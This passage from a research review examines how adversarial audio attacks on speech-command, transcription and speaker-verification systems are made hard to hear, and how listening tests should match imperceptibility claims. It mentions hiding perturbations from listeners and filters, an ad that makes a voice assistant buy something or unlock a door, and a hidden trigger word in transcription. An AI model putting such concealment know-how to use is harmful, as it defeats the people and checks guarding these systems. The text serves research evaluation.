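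Headphones can also make a perturbation harder to notice than it would be in a room. In a live attack, the voice and the perturbation come from different places, and Abdullah and colleagues list using both ears among the ways people follow speech in noise. A listener in the room could probably separate the two sounds more easily than someone hearing a recording that mixes them into one channel. None of the listening tests on speech commands checked this.

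### Does audio need its own measures?

Vadillo and Santana conclude that no audio measure models human perception realistically. They also acknowledge that image researchers had already found faults in Lp norms. This weakens the contrast that Chen and colleagues draw, because the measure image researchers agree on is inadequate too. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) reports that Lp norms do not correlate with human judgement and tests fifteen possible replacements against people's ratings, much as Liu and colleagues later did for music. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses people's preferences to guide the search for adversarial examples.

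Norms have many of the same faults in both fields. A norm can be very large even when the change is harmless, such as a slight shift of a picture. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that delaying speech by a few milliseconds gives a very large squared error but hardly affects how well people understand it. The norm can also be too small when a change is harmful. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges from a picture. The equivalent in sound is a quiet hiss in a pause.

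Other faults are specific to sound. Chen and colleagues note that people are not very sensitive to phase, the position of a wave within its cycle. Turning a recording's sound wave upside down makes no difference most people could hear, yet it amounts to adding a perturbation of $-2x$, which is 6 dB louder than the clip. Inverting a picture's brightness produces a photographic negative. Masking over time also has no counterpart within a single still picture.

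Audio needs its own measures because the ear and the eye ignore different things, but that doesn't mean perturbations are harder to hide in sound than in images. The attacks that people hear most easily had difficult goals, such as producing a whole chosen sentence or working on any speaker, while a typical image attack changes one label on one picture. Schwarzer and colleagues cite listening studies in which norm limits were enough to hide perturbations in easier audio tasks. Image attacks also become harder to hide when their goals are harder. Qin and colleagues report that an attack on images needs over 16 times as much distortion to work in the physical world. A fair comparison between audio and images would need attacks of similar difficulty.

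### How well hidden does an attack have to be?

Even a perfect measure of audibility would leave open how much an attacker needs to hide. Researchers have used three standards:

- Indistinguishable: people can't tell the altered clip from the original when they hear both.
- Unremarkable: people who hear only the altered clip find nothing suspicious about it.
- Understandable: people still hear the original word, whatever else they notice.

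Vadillo and Santana call imperceptibility a requirement. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that attackers rarely need it. They looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example.

One of their cases is a pirated broadcast of a boxing match. The pirate has to stop software from recognising the broadcast, but the picture only has to remain watchable, because the viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with cropping or a thick border. In another case, an innocent-sounding advertisement makes a voice assistant buy something or unlock a door. That sound has to be unremarkable, but nobody has a clean copy to compare it with. Sounding innocent only matters if someone is listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the order aloud,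 since a confirmation would alert the listener anyway.

The same reasoning applies to speech commands, although Gilmer and colleagues do not discuss universal perturbations for them. Someone who says "stop" will usually notice that the device hasn't stopped, however quiet the perturbation was. Hiding the sound may still keep that person from learning why. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and can go on longer, but they consider this an advantage, not a requirement.

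Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence designed only for small changes can fail against obvious ones. They tested a leading defence of the time for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered only the background, as strongly as they liked, and left the digits readable, the defence failed on every image. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, usually within about six attempts.

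One of their criticisms applies less to live speech. They object that researchers give the attacker a random picture to alter, when a real attacker could often choose or create one. But someone attacking a voice command can't choose what the speaker says or how loudly, which is why a universal perturbation would be useful.

### Testing whether a sound is plausible

Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, make a similar argument about systems that identify people by voice, such as those used by banks. They call a recording plausible if people trained to spot abnormal recordings think it could have come from an ordinary source, such as a noisy phone line. An imperceptible attack on a plausible recording meets this standard, but so can an attack that is clearly audible.

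They add that fooling people isn't enough, because software can also inspect the recording. For example, an attacker may put a perturbation between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, where people hear less well, but a filter can then easily remove it. When Travers and colleagues tried this attack on 150 recordings, the system's accuracy fell to 31.3%. Filtering out everything above 7,000 Hz, as phone equipment often does, brought it back up to 79.3%.

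Travers and colleagues therefore built an attack that tries to make the system misidentify the speaker while changing the spectrogram, the picture of the sound's frequencies over time, as little as possible. They compared it with a standard gradient attack at the point where each had reduced accuracy to 40%. Their attack had changed the spectrogram half as much, but its largest change to the sound wave was about 25% bigger. They then had to check that people would still accept the result.

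The researchers recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 119 who passed the checks. Participants first heard six example clips with the expected ratings, then rated 30 clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. The attacks capped the change to any sample at either 0.001 or 0.1. The table shows results for the larger cap, for genuine speech, and for two attacks not designed to sound like ordinary speech. The figure for the standard attack is calculated from the published differences.

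| Recording | Rated abnormal |
|---|---|
| Genuine speech, chosen at random | 30% |
| Genuine speech, noisy | 46% |
| Standard gradient attack | about 49% |
| Joint attack | 62% |
| Command hidden in a song | 94% |
| Speech with an added tone | 94% |

With the smaller cap, people rated both the standard and the joint attack as normal at most five percentage points less often than clean genuine speech, and at least 13 points more often than randomly chosen genuine speech. The second comparison favors the attacks, because Travers and colleagues had picked fairly clean recordings to alter. The test also included only two clips of each kind of genuine speech, so a single odd recording could shift the percentages a lot.

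The song result mostly shows that plausibility depends on the setting. Even an unaltered song would be out of place in a bank's voice check, and the test included no unaltered songs. The tested clip might pass unnoticed in a café.

Travers and colleagues' smaller cap is close to the size of the perturbations in the Basque study, assuming both use a scale from −1 to 1. Yet in medium-loud recordings, the Basque study's listeners could nearly always tell the altered clip from the clean one. The two results are compatible because the recordings and attacks differed, and because people can easily tell two clips apart without finding either abnormal.

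### A claim needs a test that matches it

Travers and colleagues also argue that nobody can verify imperceptibility, because it would have to hold for every listener, volume, headphone and room. Even with fixed equipment, they found that what they could hear depended on the volume and how hard they concentrated. No test can cover all listeners, but a test can support a claim about particular listeners and conditions, and it can refute a broader one. Travers and colleagues accept that anyone who claims imperceptibility should test it in a soundproof room with controlled headphones.

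They consider such control irrelevant to plausibility, which goes too far, because someone whose volume is too low to hear a hiss will rate the clip as normal. Their checks used loud, pure tones, which could detect people who had no sound or weren't interested, but not people with poor headphones.

Whether an attack needs to be imperceptible is a separate question from whether a paper can claim that it is. Qin and colleagues define an imperceptible attack as one where people can't tell the altered recording from the original. They consider playing single clips to listeners the closest test to a real attack. Their masked attack did well on that test, which is good evidence that it sounds unremarkable. But people who heard both versions could often pick out the original, so the attack did not fully meet the paper's definition. Schwarzer and colleagues also require the altered recording to sound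 identical to the original, and they used an ABX test, which is suited to that claim.

| Standard | Suitable test | Needed for comparison | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | ABX, or same-or-different, with good headphones and a fixed volume | Trials with an easy difference, and identical pairs in a same-or-different test | The result rules out that people hear the difference in more than a small share of trials |
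| Unremarkable | One clip at a time, with no original | Clean clips of similar quality, under the same instructions | Altered and clean clips get nearly the same ratings |
| Understandable | People write down the word without seeing it first | Clean clips of the same words | People make hardly any more mistakes on the altered clips |

Researchers testing an attack that should be unremarkable also have to decide who is listening, because the attack could pass with one group and fail with another. A bank's fraud investigator expects trickery and can replay a recording, while someone at home hears the sound once and isn't looking for anything. Travers and colleagues' short training suits the investigator. *GhostPrefix* told people that they were hearing everyday sounds, which is closer to the situation at home.

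A mismatch between claim and test can be hard to spot. *GhostWord* (2026) presents an attack on transcription that hides a trigger in one word of a sentence. Twenty people heard 50 altered recordings and tried to pick the altered word from three candidates, or answered "None". They were right 42.4% of the time, which the paper describes as only modestly above guessing. Listeners noticed the trigger in about 14% of cases if they chose evenly among the three words whenever they heard nothing, but in the full 42.4% if they answered "None" instead.

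The same people then learned where the altered word was and rated how clear it sounded. About 95% of the answers were "clear" or "understandable". But people had already seen the altered word among the three candidates. Words are much easier to make out when you know what to expect, so asking people to write down the sentence first would have better tested whether it kept its meaning.

One study can test all three standards if listeners name the word and judge the single clip before they hear the original, because afterwards they know what to listen for. Vadillo and Santana used this order, but only their ABX test checks whether an attack is imperceptible, as they require.
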